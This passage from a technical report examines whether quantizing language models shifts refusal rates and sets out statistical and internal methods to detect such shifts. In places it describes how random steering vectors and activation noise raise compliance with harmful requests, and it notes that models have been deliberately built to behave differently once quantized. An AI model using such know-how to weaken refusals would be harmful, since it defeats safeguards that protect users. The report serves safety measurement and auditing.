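We can split these changes in the same way as Kaya's rounding results. The part that reverses with the vector falls from 22 to 6 points in Qwen2.5-7B, from 21 to 6 in Qwen2.5-14B and from 12 to 2 in Llama, so the repair removed most of the directional effect.

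In the Qwen models, the repair also had another effect, because attack success fell below its original level with either sign of the vector. A simple push toward refusal can't explain this, since reversing it would raise attack success. The search used both signs, so it may have found vectors that promote refusal either way. This would make the repair more useful, but it means the low attack success rates overstate how much of the original harm came from a separable component.

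Llama behaved differently before the repair, becoming less safe with both signs. The part of its change that doesn't reverse with the sign roughly quadrupled when the strength doubled, from 4.0 points at a strength of 0.5 to 16.7 at a strength of 1. Undirected noise should have this effect on a model that starts by refusing almost everything.

### Random directions and noise

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added 1,000 random vectors, one at a time, to the activations of two models and gave each steered model 100 harmful requests. On average, Llama3-8B complied with 17% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B with 10%. Across all their models and prompts, they reported that random steering raised compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The conference version lowers that range to between 1% and 13%.

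These edits were large. In the tests on 100 requests, the vectors were twice as long as a typical activation in Llama3-8B and 1.5 times as long in Qwen2.5-7B. Later layers normalize the activations before using them, so adding a vector that is twice as long as the original activation and at right angles to it reduces the original signal to about 45% of its former strength. This could shrink the margin for refusal even if the vector has no component along the refusal direction.

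Stronger steering didn't always increase compliance. In Falcon3-7B, compliance on a single test request peaked when the steering vectors were as long as a typical activation. Longer vectors made replies less coherent, and the judge counted incoherent replies as safe.

Compliance starts at 0% and can only rise, so the threshold effect described earlier would explain why the vectors reduce refusal rather than increase it. A single random vector can still push all the prompts in one direction, because the model receives the same vector at every token. Vectors that push away from refusal raise the average, but those that push toward it can't lower compliance below 0%, so the average over 1,000 vectors can rise even if their pushes cancel.

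An experimenter could test whether the threshold effect explains the compliance by reversing each vector that caused it, or by using requests that the model refuses about half the time. If random vectors still raised compliance on those requests, the threshold effect would be a poor explanation.

Fresh noise at every token should shift activations less consistently in one direction, because much of it averages out, but it can still weaken refusal. In 2025, Shahani and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open models and found that harmful output became more common. This increase, too, is expected from the threshold effect in models that mostly refuse, so it is not evidence that the noise favors compliance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* that approximating activations to save computation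 can also weaken safety.

### Equal size, unequal effect

The most direct comparison of structured and random activation errors comes from interpretability research on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction has a recognizable meaning. The difference between the sum and the original activation is the reconstruction error.

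In 2024, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 with their autoencoder reconstructions. This changed the next-token probabilities much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction did. The result puzzled researchers because they had trained the autoencoders to keep the reconstruction error small.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed the result in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, but traced much of it to the choice of control. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations, and, separately, the difference between two real activations from other text. Both kinds of error changed the output about as much as reconstruction errors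 did, although the match varied between layers.

The control matters because two errors of the same size can differ greatly in effect, even if neither favors a particular outcome. GPT-2's smallest version has 768 activation values per token. If only 100 directions strongly affect its output, an error spread evenly over all directions has about 13% of its squared length in those 100. An error shaped like real activations may have most of its squared length there, which would give it a much larger effect.

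Reconstruction errors are nevertheless systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. Prompts with similar activations should therefore get similar errors, which could shift their margins the same way, but it is unknown whether this happens. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that researchers have not adequately measured how these errors affect the text a model generates, and the experiments on GPT-2 measured changes in next-token probabilities, not refusals.

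## What a bound on each weight's error does and does not guarantee

With round-to-nearest, no weight moves by more than half a step, provided the grid covers every weight. A weight outside the grid is clipped to the nearest end, which can move it much further. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a grid with steps of 0.1 that ends at 24.5. A value of 30 becomes 24.5, an error of 55 steps.

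GPTQ can change a weight by more than half a step even without clipping, because it rounds weights that it has already adjusted, and an adjusted weight may be far from its original value. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*, expect most weights to stay within a few steps of their original values, but they construct cases in which a single weight's movement grows with the square root of the number of inputs to the layer.

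Whatever the method, anyone with both files can measure the largest error. Call it *h*.

### From a weight bound to a margin bound

To first order, the change in a margin is Σ *g*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, the sum of each weight's sensitivity times its error. A sum can't be larger than the combined sizes of its terms, so

|change in margin| ≤ Σ |*g*ᵢ| |*e*ᵢ| ≤ *h* Σ |*g*ᵢ|

The change reaches this limit if every error has size *h* and the same sign as its sensitivity. A decision with a margin above the limit can't flip, as long as the first-order formula holds.

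For a billion weights with equal sensitivities, the limit is 10⁹ *gh*, about 55,000 times the typical change from independent errors. Suppose random 4-bit errors typically move a margin by 0.2, and each extra bit halves the step:

| Bits per weight | Typical change from random errors | Limit from the weight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 11,000 |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 680 |
| 12 | 0.0008 | 43 |
| 16 | 0.00005 | 2.7 |

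A margin of 5 is 25 times the typical change at 4 bits, so random errors would almost never reverse the decision. But the bound on each weight's error can guarantee the decision only at about 15 bits or more, and quantizing to 15 bits saves almost no space.

Even this limit relies on the first-order formula. A full guarantee would have to follow the error through every layer and assume the largest possible amplification at each one. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, considered this approach and rejected it. If each of 80 layers can enlarge an error by a factor of 1.5, the total factor is 1.5⁸⁰, or more than 10¹⁴. The 1.5 is their illustration, but even a factor of 1.1 per layer would give a total of about 2,000.

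The bound on each weight's error holds, but it allows both random errors and fully aligned ones. Kaya's reversed errors stayed within the same bound as the real ones and moved Llama's compliance in the opposite direction. The rank-one change described earlier could stretch an input much further than a random change with entries of the same size. Researchers have also deliberately built models that behave differently once quantized, so the bound alone can't rule out a shift.

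### Rounding up, down or to nearest

In *Up or Down?* (2020), Nagel, Amjad and colleagues rounded the weights in only the first layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, to 4 bits. They then tested the classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Rounding of the first layer | Largest possible error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight to nearest | Half a step | 52.29% |
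| Every weight up | One step | 0.10% |
| Every weight down | One step | 0.10% |
| Up or down at random, average of 100 draws | One step | 52.06% |
| Up or down at random, best of 100 draws | One step | 63.06% |

An accuracy of 0.10% is no better than guessing. The accuracy of the 100 random draws had a standard deviation of 5.52 points, and 48 of them did better than rounding to nearest, even though the draws allowed errors twice as large.

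The size of the errors explains only part of the collapse. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, rounding them all up gives twice the average squared error of random rounding and four times that of rounding to nearest. The excess over rounding to nearest comes entirely from an offset of half a step that all the weights share, and the errors scatter around that offset no more than they do with rounding to nearest. The first layer multiplies pixels by its weights, and neighboring pixels tend to be similar, so a shared offset probably adds up across them instead of cancelling.

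Nagel and colleagues explain the general principle with two weights whose errors, *e*₁ and *e*₂, raise the loss in proportion to

*e*₁² + *e*₂² + *e*₁*e*₂

The last term depends on the signs of the errors. The total is 0.48 if both errors are +0.4 of a step, and 0.16 if one is +0.4 and the other is −0.4.

Suppose the nearest grid point gives an error of +0.4 for both weights. Rounding the second weight the other way gives it a larger error, −0.6, but lowers the total from 0.48 to 0.28. Rounding to nearest minimizes each error separately and ignores this interaction.

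AdaRound rounds each weight up or down so that the layer's output changes as little as possible on a small set of unlabeled images. This gives a weaker bound on each weight's error than rounding to nearest, but it produces a better model. Nagel and colleagues used it to quantize all of ResNet18's weights to 4 bits and lost less than 1 point of accuracy.

### Bounds on a layer's output

GPTQ also tries to preserve each layer's output. If *X* contains the layer's inputs on sample text, *W* its original weights and *Q* the rounded ones, it tries to minimize

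|*XW* − *XQ*|²

Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, proved that GPTQ is identical to a 1986 algorithm by Babai for finding a nearby point on a lattice, provided GPTQ processes the weights in reverse order. Babai's error bound therefore applies to GPTQ when no weights are clipped. For one output of the layer, it is

squared output error ≤ ¼ Σ *d*ⱼ²

where *d*ⱼ is the change in output from moving weight *j* by one step, after the weights still to be rounded have compensated as far as they can. The bound is tight, meaning that some weights actually reach it. If the remaining errors are spread evenly within half a step on either side, the average is (1/12) Σ *d*ⱼ², a third of the maximum.

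The largest output error is therefore about 1.7 times the typical one, whereas the largest change in the margin was 55,000 times the typical change. The first ratio is much smaller because squared errors can't cancel. But squaring also discards the signs of the errors, so the bound gives no information about direction.

In a layer with 4,096 outputs, an error aligned with the margin's sensitivities typically moves the margin 64 times as far as an unrelated error of the same length, and can either raise or lower it.

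GPTQ's bound still improves on the one for round-to-nearest. The round-to-nearest bound is proportional to the spectral norm of *X*, which is the most that the inputs can amplify a weight error. Zhang and colleagues show that GPTQ's bound can use roughly the typical length of a column of *X* instead. If a layer has 4,096 identical input columns, the GPTQ bound is 64 times smaller, because GPTQ can offset an error on one weight by changing any other.

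A small total error can also include a large change in one output. If 4,096 token scores each move by 0.01, the total error has a length of 0.64. If only one score moves, by 0.64, the length is the same, but that change could reverse a margin of 0.3 between "I" and "Sure".

So Zhang and colleagues also bounded the error in each output separately, for a version of GPTQ that rounds up or down at random. The top token stays the same if every score moves by less than half the gap between the top two, which is 0.15 for a gap of 0.3. The bound holds with high probability, but only for the sample inputs and for one layer at a time.

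### When the size of the errors is enough

The best case for relying on size alone concerns average loss. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, derived this approximation:

expected perplexity ≈ original perplexity + Σ *α*ₗ*t*ₗ²

Here *t*ₗ² is the squared size of the errors in layer *l*, divided by the squared size of its weights. The constant *α*ₗ depends on the layer but not on the quantization method. If the approximation holds, one can predict a build's perplexity without knowing the pattern of its errors.

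It requires three assumptions:

- The original weights are at a local minimum of perplexity, or the rounding is random with an average error of zero.
- Perplexity varies smoothly near the original weights, and the errors are small.
- Within a layer, errors in different directions raise perplexity by about the same amount.

The assumption about directions matters most, because it removes the interactions in the two-weight example. For the ResNet18 layer, an equivalent formula would predict about twice as much damage from rounding every weight up as from rounding at random. In fact, the network worked almost normally after random rounding but was reduced to guessing when every weight was rounded up. The errors from rounding up may have been too large for the formula to apply, but their directions were also far from random.

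Random rotations make the assumption more reasonable. Multiplying a block of weights by a random rotation, and the activations by the matching one, leaves the layer's output unchanged before rounding. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the pair (0.8, 0) into about (0.57, 0.57). The largest value falls, so the grid can use smaller steps. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), randomly rotating a vector with *d* entries reduces the ratio of its largest entry to a typical one from as much as about √*d* to about √(log *d*).

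Rotating the weights back after rounding mixes their errors. In a block of 1,024 weights, each original weight's error is a combination of 1,024 rounding errors with random signs, which usually behaves much like Gaussian noise. In the worst case, all 1,024 errors could push one weight in the same direction and move it by 32 times the half-step bound. Rotation therefore weakens the guarantee for each weight but makes the typical error smaller and less structured.

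Malinovskii and colleagues combined rotations with a grid designed for Gaussian values. For Llama 3.1 8B, the theorem predicted perplexity accurately above about 3 bits per weight, but not below. Their method needs no sample text, yet a version that gives more bits to sensitive layers reached a perplexity of 5.91 at 4 bits, compared with about 6.23 for both GPTQ and AWQ and 5.61 for the original model.

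This is good evidence that size can predict average loss at ordinary precisions. But rotation doesn't help with every number format. Jokar reports that in MXFP4, rotations within each block help, while one fixed rotation across the whole vector does severe damage. Jokar doesn't explain the difference.

### Why the prediction need not extend to refusal

The linearity theorem depends on the first-order term disappearing. Training makes that term disappear for the average loss, but not necessarily for the refusal margin on a single prompt, so the pattern of weight errors can still determine whether the model becomes more or less likely to refuse.

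Random rounding with an average error of zero would remove this term only on average over many builds. A formula based on size could at best predict the average change in refusals across those builds, not the change in any one file.

Averaging the loss over tokens also hides changes. Xu points out that the gradients of different tokens can cancel in the average even when the losses on individual tokens change a lot. Suppose a test text has 100,000 tokens, and 50 of them are the first tokens of refusals. If rounding lowers the log-probability of each of those 50 by 2, their probabilities fall by 86%, but the average loss rises by only 0.001. Most test texts contain no refusals, so the average loss on them would not include even that small rise.

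GPTQ's objective has a similar limitation because it treats every sample token as equally important. Xu proposes giving more weight to tokens whose loss is more sensitive to the layer's output. In numerical simulations, this method added about a third as much loss as GPTQ. But it would protect refusals only if the sample text contained them.

Internal measurements also suggest that perplexity misses some changes. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, a 2026 study of Gemma-2-2B, rounding to 7 bits lowered perplexity by 5.65% but degraded 18.7% of the active features found by a sparse autoencoder. Perplexity is a poor measure of ability here, because the unrounded model's perplexity was unusually high, at 459, or 46 when each token was given more context. The degraded features also may not have affected the model's behavior.

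### Agreement on individual decisions

A model's decisions can change even when its accuracy barely changes, so a guarantee about decisions has to be based on comparing the decisions themselves. In a July 2026 experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, rounding a classifier's weights to 6 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.29 points but changed 5.3% of its decisions. Among decisions near the boundary between two categories, 24.5% changed.

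Such changes can matter even when accuracy stays the same. *The Vulnerability Window* reports that 4-bit rounding made 60 of a small reward model's 2,985 decisions worse and 59 better. When choosing the best of 64 solutions to each math problem in a set, the rounded model made a different choice from the original on 34.5% of the problems. Many of the solutions reached the same answer, so the final answer changed much less often.

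One can limit the number of changed decisions without assuming that errors are random. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) derives such a limit for programs that find the stored items most similar to a query. In its simplest form, for any threshold *τ*,

share of decisions that flip ≤ share with margins of at most *τ* + share with errors of at least *τ*

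An error can flip a decision only if it is at least as large as the decision's margin. If 5% of prompts have margins of at most 1, and rounding moves the margin by 1 or more on 2% of prompts, at most 7% of decisions can flip, so the refusal rate can shift by at most 7 percentage points.

This limit is useful only when the errors in the margins have been measured. In the billion-weight example, the bound on each weight guarantees only that no error exceeds 11,000, so the second share is certain to be zero only when *τ* is above 11,000. At such a *τ*, the first share is 100%, because every realistic margin is below 11,000.

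### Statistical and exact guarantees

Lazem and Teahan use calibration to get a statistical guarantee. They tested eleven models with 7 to 72 billion weights on a narrow medical task, accepting or rejecting a proposed fact about a patient. They compared each quantized model with its original on 1,250 decisions and looked for a margin above which the two disagreed at most 5% of the time, with 90% confidence. The quantized model handles decisions above that margin, and the original handles the rest.

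The table shows the share of decisions that the quantized models could handle:

| Quantization | Lowest of the eleven models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, round-to-nearest | 99.8% | 100% |
| 4 bits, round-to-nearest | 0% | 94% |
| 4 bits, NF4 (uneven grid) | 82.2% | 100% |

A quantized model can meet an overall limit on disagreement and still disagree too often on either acceptances or rejections. OpenBioLLM-70B in the NF4 format met the 5% target overall, but 17.4% of its rejections disagreed with the original model. It rejected few proposals, so these errors barely affected the total. Lazem and Teahan therefore set separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections. OpenBioLLM-70B had too few rejections to meet the target for them, so the original model had to handle them all.

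The same precaution would make sense for refusals and compliant replies, but the guarantee depends on future requests resembling the calibration set. That is reasonable to assume for a fixed medical task but much less so for jailbreaks, because attackers look for prompts that the calibration set didn't include.

An exact guarantee is possible for small networks. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen calculate a confidence level that the quantized network can't exceed on any input where it disagrees with the original. If its confidence on an input is above that level, its answer must match the original's. Otherwise, the program runs networks with progressively more bits until it can guarantee a match.

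On small networks for handwritten digits, tabular data and aircraft collision avoidance, this method gave the same classification as the original network on every possible input, using an average of 1/3.8 of the computation. Ordinary quantization reduced computation by a further factor of about 1.4 but didn't always match the original.

The calculation is hard because quantizing activations adds many more cases to check. A common type of unit computes a function with two straight pieces, but its 8-bit version has 256. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) calculate guaranteed limits on the output error by tracking the range of values each layer can produce. On the collision-avoidance networks, their limits were about 70 to 85% narrower than an earlier method's when the inputs could vary only slightly, but wider when the inputs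 could vary more.

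## How to tell a directional shift from random change

Exact guarantees exist only for small networks, so finding out whether a build of a chat model refuses more or less often than the original requires testing both. A careful test has five stages: giving both models the same prompts, counting the changes in each direction, testing whether the difference could be due to chance, repeating the comparison with a build that should not differ from the original, and using random errors of the same size to look for the cause.

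### Counting changes in both directions

Both models should run in the same program with the same chat format, decoding settings and judge, because these can affect results as much as rounding does. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) asked four models and their 4-bit builds the same knowledge questions in three different wordings. Accuracy varied by 2 to 10 points with the wording, while rounding to 4 bits changed it by at most 3.2 points on any of four tests. The wording comparison used only 50 questions, so some of that variation is chance.

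Suppose *b* refusals turn into compliance and *c* compliant replies turn into refusals, out of *n* prompts. Then

shift in compliance = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

churn = (*b* + *c*)/*n*

Someone who counts only *b* will find lost refusals in almost any build, just as a count of newly biased answers can only rise.

McNemar's test compares *b* with *c* and ignores the prompts whose outcome stayed the same. If there is no underlying shift, each change is equally likely to go either way, so *b* should behave like the number of heads in *b* + *c* coin tosses. In the 100-prompt example near the start, eight changes toward compliance and two away from it gave a shift of +6 points. Ten coin tosses split at least that unevenly 11% of the time, so the shift could easily be chance. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B had 68 changes toward harm and 33 away from it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven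 in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) recommends an exact version of this test for compressed models. The paper notes that many comparisons treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. With scores near 50% and churn of 10%, this makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large, so detecting the same change takes five times as many prompts. The paper's test detects only a loss of accuracy. For refusals, a two-sided test makes more sense, because builds have shifted in both directions.

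Prompts whose scores stay the same across repeated runs use compute but help little in detecting a shift. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times with some randomness on 12,032 questions, and its score never changed on 5,604 of them. The remaining questions included 86% of the changes that 4-bit rounding caused. Testing only those questions can detect a shift with less compute, but it exaggerates the size of the shift in percentage points.

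### How many prompts are enough

Each prompt adds +1, −1 or 0 to *b* − *c*. When the shift is small, the variance of that number is close to the churn, so the measured shift has a standard error of about √(churn/*n*). A shift is significant at the 5% level if it lies 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true shift must lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. This gives

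*n* ≈ 2.80² × churn / shift²

For a 5-point shift and 10% churn, *n* is 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.05², or about 314 prompts. At 18% churn, roughly what Kaya found in two of the three 4-bit builds with a forced start, *n* is about 565 prompts.

| True shift | 5% churn | 10% churn | 18% churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 157 | 314 | 565 |
| 3 points | 436 | 871 | 1,568 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 14,112 |

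Kaya's 562 forced-start prompts were just enough to detect a 5-point shift reliably. Kadadekar used 220 harmful prompts per build, enough to detect a shift of about 6 points at 10% churn.

The tester has to guess the churn in advance. Zhuang and colleagues recommend committing to an upper limit before the test and recalculating if the measured churn might exceed it. They couldn't do this themselves because they hadn't kept the results for individual questions. Their largest difference was 3.2 points on 500 questions. They note that this is below the 4.0 points their design could reliably detect, assuming 10% churn, but that figure is used to choose the size of a test. At that churn, any observed difference of at least 2.8 points would be significant, including theirs, although one such result among 16 comparisons is not surprising.

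The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six paraphrases of most questions and treats each question, not each paraphrase, as one unit. Likewise, thirty harmful requests, each placed in ten jailbreak templates, make 300 prompts but carry less information than 300 separate requests.

### When the difference is not significant

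With 100 prompts and 10% churn, a test has only a 35% chance of detecting a true shift of 5 points, so a real shift of that size would usually produce a result of "no significant difference". Zhuang and colleagues suggest describing effects too small for the design to detect as "not power-distinguishable at this sample size" rather than as small.

An equivalence test can support the claim that a build hasn't shifted much. The tester first chooses the largest acceptable shift, say 5 points in either direction. One test then checks whether the true shift is above −5, and another checks whether it is below +5. The build passes if both results are significant, which amounts to the 90% confidence interval lying entirely between −5 and +5.

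Two builds that both show a shift of zero can get different verdicts because their intervals differ in width. In this report's first table, five of 100 prompts changed in each direction, which gives a 90% interval of ±5.2 points, so the build fails. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B with a forced start also had a shift of zero, but it was tested on 562 prompts and had 18.5% churn. Its interval is about ±3.0 points, so it would pass with a 5-point limit but not with a 2-point one.

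If the true shift is zero, the test needs about 340 prompts at 10% churn, or 620 at 18%, for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point limit. With a 2-point limit and 10% churn, it needs more than 2,100. The test also doesn't measure churn, and the Llama build would pass even though nearly a fifth of its outcomes changed.

Audits rarely include this step. Kadadekar counts quality as stable if it falls by no more than 2 points, and acknowledges that this is a practical tolerance, not a formal test of equivalence.

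### A build that should not differ

Some churn comes from the test itself. Kübler and colleagues measured this churn by running the same Llama-3.1-8B weights in a different program and on different chips, which should make no difference in exact arithmetic. They then compared the results with those of quantized versions on 25,282 questions.

| Change | Answers that changed between right and wrong | Change in accuracy, in points | Significant loss |
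|---|---|---|---|
| Same setup, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 | No |
| Different program | 2.8% | +0.08 | No |
| Different chips | 2.7% | +0.14 | No |
| 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 | No |
| 8-bit attention | 9.0% | −0.79 | Yes |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | Yes |

The two 8-bit versions have almost the same churn, but only one lost accuracy, so you can't tell from the amount of churn whether there is a shift.

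For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the background variation can be much larger. Kübler and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that accuracy differed by up to 9% between setups that should have been equivalent. When a program samples replies at random, the natural baseline is a second run of the original model, which Kaplan calls a null test. The two runs should differ only by chance, so any difference beyond that means something is wrong with the test.

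An 8-bit build, like the one Kaya used, is a slightly different baseline because rounding to 8 bits changes the weights a little. It helps show whether a shift grows with coarser rounding. But finding a significant shift at 4 bits and none at 8 bits doesn't prove that the two builds differ. To test that, the tester can compare the two builds directly with McNemar's test.

Neither kind of baseline catches every fault. In one test by Kübler and colleagues, the accuracy of a 4-bit Llama-3.3-70B fell from 57% to 18%. A spot check in another program showed a much smaller drop, which pointed to a bug in the first program rather than the rounding.

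### Looking for the cause

A significant McNemar test shows that a build's rate differs from the original's on prompts like those in the test, but not that the errors had a direction. In the earlier example of undirected noise and a model that refuses 95% of requests, a test on 1,000 prompts would find about 38 changes toward compliance and 2 toward refusal. This difference is highly significant, even though the noise favored neither outcome.

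Random controls of the same size as the rounding error can separate the effect of the error's pattern from that of its size, as they did in Kaya's two cases. Kaya had six controls for each model, but showing at the 5% level that rounding shifts refusals more than individual random errors do takes at least 19. With 19 controls, a rounding error that was just another random draw would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest of the twenty shifts. Each control requires a full run of the test.

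### What average scores miss

In 2024, Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that six quantization methods changed accuracy by no more than 2% across seven tests, while up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. Gaussian noise in the weights had a similar effect, lowering Llama-3-8B's score on school math problems from 49.4% to 49.0% but flipping 8.2% of the answers.

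"Accuracy Is Not All You Need" attributes the balance between gained and lost correct answers to the thinner margins of wrong answers, which flipped at least twice as often as right ones. It proposes judging compressed models by their flips, or by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and compressed models' probabilities. Both measures detect any change, regardless of direction.

Kübler and colleagues object that answers also flip between right and wrong without any compression, and that an accuracy loss below 2% can still be significant. Both sides have a point, because flips count changes in either direction, while a loss of accuracy is a net change in one direction. For refusals, both the number of flips and the net change are worth reporting.

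Perplexity hides changes for a similar reason. Dutta and colleagues compared the log-probability of each token in a reference text before and after quantization, and the differences looked roughly like symmetric noise, which largely cancels in the average. A change in perplexity shows whether the model predicts text better or worse, not whether it refuses more or less often.

Text quality is no better a guide, because it didn't reliably track safety. Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways and calculated each correlation separately for six models. In every pairing, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Unrelated measures would produce nearly the same result. If the sign for each model were a coin toss, all six signs in a pairing would agree only 3% of the time. The mixed signs therefore don't show that the relationship between quality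 and safety differs between models.

### Measurements inside the model

Kadadekar also looked for internal signs of danger in six unrounded models and their 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Four probes barely separated the dangerous builds, which had lost refusals but not text quality, from the rest:

- **Uncertainty about the first token** changed about as much in dangerous builds as in others.
- **The refusal direction** had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original in every build.
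- **Confidence measures** were almost uncorrelated with changes in refusal wording.
- **Neurons that respond differently to harmful requests** had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but this was equally true of safe and dangerous builds.

With only 11 quantized builds, a moderate relationship could go unnoticed. The high cosine similarity is also less reassuring than it sounds. The refusal direction is a difference between two averages, so if rounding adds the same vector **s** to both, then

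(harmful average + **s**) − (harmless average + **s**) = the original direction

Cosine similarity measures whether the direction has turned, not whether the model's activations have moved along it. It would be exactly 1 even if **s** pushed the activations for every prompt toward compliance, or if rounding halved the distance between the averages.

Averaging the difference in activations between two models on the same text picks up an offset shared across prompts, because differences that vary from prompt to prompt tend to cancel. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies this idea to models trained on a narrow subject. The average is a vector, and a researcher has to compare it with the refusal direction to learn whether it points toward refusal. In Kaya's builds, however, movement along the refusal direction predicted behavior poorly.

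*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a measure of whether a model recognizes danger. Just before the reply begins, the method lists the 100 tokens in each layer that the activations make most available for later use, and counts how many are on a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality. The recognition score is the chance that a dangerous prompt has a higher count than a harmless prompt with alarming words, so 0.5 means no recognition. The table gives recognition scores and the share of harmful replies to 313 dangerous prompts, first for the original model and then for the 4-bit build.

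| Model | Recognition | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 → 0.979 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

The score is signed, so it distinguishes a rise in recognition from a fall. It also clearly identified the model whose refusal direction was gone. But the largest fall, in Qwen3-1.7B, came with slightly fewer harmful replies. Prosvirnin and colleagues present the score as a way to notice damage before it affects behavior. None of their 4-bit builds gave harmful replies more often than its original model, so the experiment can't show whether a fall in recognition predicts more harmful replies. The score also shares a weakness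 with cosine similarity, because it doesn't change when the same amount is added to the count for every prompt.

Behavioral tests sometimes miss a change that internal measurements detect. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, internal trait measurements and behavior shifted together as the harmful share rose. In Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, the internal measurements also shifted steadily, but the answers looked like those of a model trained on correct advice even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning turned off, the same fine-tuned models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A finding of no shift therefore applies only to the reasoning setting tested.

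### An index that found every dangerous build

Kadadekar had more success with an index of changes in the wording of refusals. The index combines changes in four features: how often the most common opening occurs, how many openings are unique, how evenly the openings are spread, and how long the refusals are. With a cutoff of 0.10, it flagged 22 of 45 altered builds, including all ten that Kadadekar had classed as dangerous or nearly so.

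This is weak validation, because the weights of the four features came from their correlations with lost refusals in the same 45 builds. Kadadekar also left out one build at a time, recalculated the weights from the other 44, and scored that build. The index still flagged all ten. But Kadadekar had already chosen the features and the cutoff using all 45 builds, and the other 44 usually included builds of the same model. Leaving out all builds of a model would be a harder test, and fixing the features, weights and cutoff in advance and then testing new models would be harder still.

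Refusal losses were measured by searching for stock phrases, so a build that only reworded its refusals could raise the index and appear to have lost them. The index also flagged all 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, but these ran in a different program from their baselines, so the index may have partly detected the change of program.

Even a well-validated index of this kind would detect a change but not its direction, because it uses the absolute size of each difference. It also requires the build's replies to harmful requests, which can be used to count refusals directly. Kadadekar recommends using it only to decide which builds need a direct safety test.

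### Testing a model behind an API

Many people use a model only through an API, a service that takes prompts and returns replies. They can't inspect its weights or activations, and the provider may have quantized it without telling them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. They measure how often two replies to the same prompt match, position by position, and calculate

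distance = matches within the API's replies + matches within the copy's replies − 2 × matches between the two

A statistical test can check whether a service runs the same model as a reference copy by measuring the distance between their replies. If they run the same model, any distance should be due to chance. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected quantization and similar changes 77% of the time. In summer 2024, it detected differences between 11 of 31 commercial Llama services and the weights Meta had released.

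The distance measures any change in the text. Replacing "matches" with "both refused" still wouldn't show the direction of a change, because the formula would average the squared change in refusal rate on each prompt, so opposite changes on two prompts would add up instead of cancelling. To find a directional shift, the tester has to average the signed changes before squaring.

Later tests are cheaper or harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids query patterns that a dishonest provider could recognize. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. A tiny change in the weights can break such a tie, so the test costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones. Both tests detect any change,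 whether or not it is directional. The second could be adapted to find a direction by using prompts where "I" and "Sure" are nearly tied and counting how often the model now favors each, but it would greatly exaggerate the size of the shift on ordinary prompts.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a test that reports the direction of a shift. A language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and describes a possible difference between them, such as one model giving more warnings. A blinded test then checks for that difference on new prompts and corrects for the number of differences proposed. This method can reveal shifts that nobody thought to measure, but it needs the same controls as a refusal test.
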